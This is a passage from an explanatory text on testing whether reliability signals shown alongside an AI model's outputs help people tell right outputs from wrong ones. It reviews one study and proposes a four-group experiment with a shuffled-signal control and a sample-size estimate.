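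Ventura and colleagues also compared the ratings with how often the model was right. The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between the two, while the introduction added only about 3%. They infer that people noticed differences in quality, but much of the 31% may arise because the model's accuracy differed between sets. For example, if everyone gave an average rating of 70 regardless of the set, and the model was right in 12 of 15 cases in one set (80%) and 6 of 15 in another (40%), the gaps would be 10 and 30 points even though nobody had noticed a difference. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

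Ratings didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases either, which isn't surprising, since participants never learned which predictions were right. All five groups saw the reliability score, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

### An experiment for a new signal

A developer with a new signal can test it with four groups. All of them see the same cases, with the model's output and the display:

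1. The first group gets no signal.
2. The second gets the true signal.
3. The third gets a shuffled signal, which means the true values reassigned to the cases at random.
4. The fourth gets the model's confidence in place of the signal.

Shuffling is better than inventing random numbers because the third group then sees the same values as the second, with the same design and description, but without the link between each value and its case. The program should shuffle the values separately for each participant, so that one lucky arrangement doesn't affect the whole group. Because the third group receives false information, the study should use past cases with known answers and tell participants about the shuffling afterwards.

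The study should compare the groups on *R* − *W*. The signal fails if the second group does no better than the third, even if both accept fewer wrong outputs than the first. In that case, people have only become more cautious, as they did with He and colleagues' random score. The signal is not worth adding if the second group does no better than the fourth, since confidence is already available. If the finished interface will show both the signal and confidence, a fifth group should see both.

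The third group's results can also be used to estimate how much harm a broken signal would do. Suppose its members accept 80% of outputs with a high value and 40% of those with a low one, even though the values are meaningless. They are relying heavily on the signal, so a software fault or a change in the data that made it wrong would directly affect their decisions. In that case, the developer should monitor the signal in use or show evidence that readers can check for themselves.

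Such an experiment needs more people than most of these studies had. If *R* is around 80% and *W* around 50%, reliably detecting a 10-point difference in *R* − *W* between two groups takes about 640 judgements of right outputs and 640 of wrong ones in each group. If each person judges 20 cases, that is 64 people per group. In practice it takes more, because judgements by the same person or about the same case tend to be alike.

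If the signal is about the display, such as a report that a heatmap passed its deletion test, participants should instead predict what the model will do, for instance whether its score will drop when someone covers the highlighted crack in the mug. Their predictions should be more accurate with the true signal than with the shuffled one. Participants should also say whether they accept the flag. If a passed test makes them accept more flags, both correct and incorrect, they are treating evidence about the heatmap as evidence about the photograph. The signal should then be redesigned, even if their predictions have improved.
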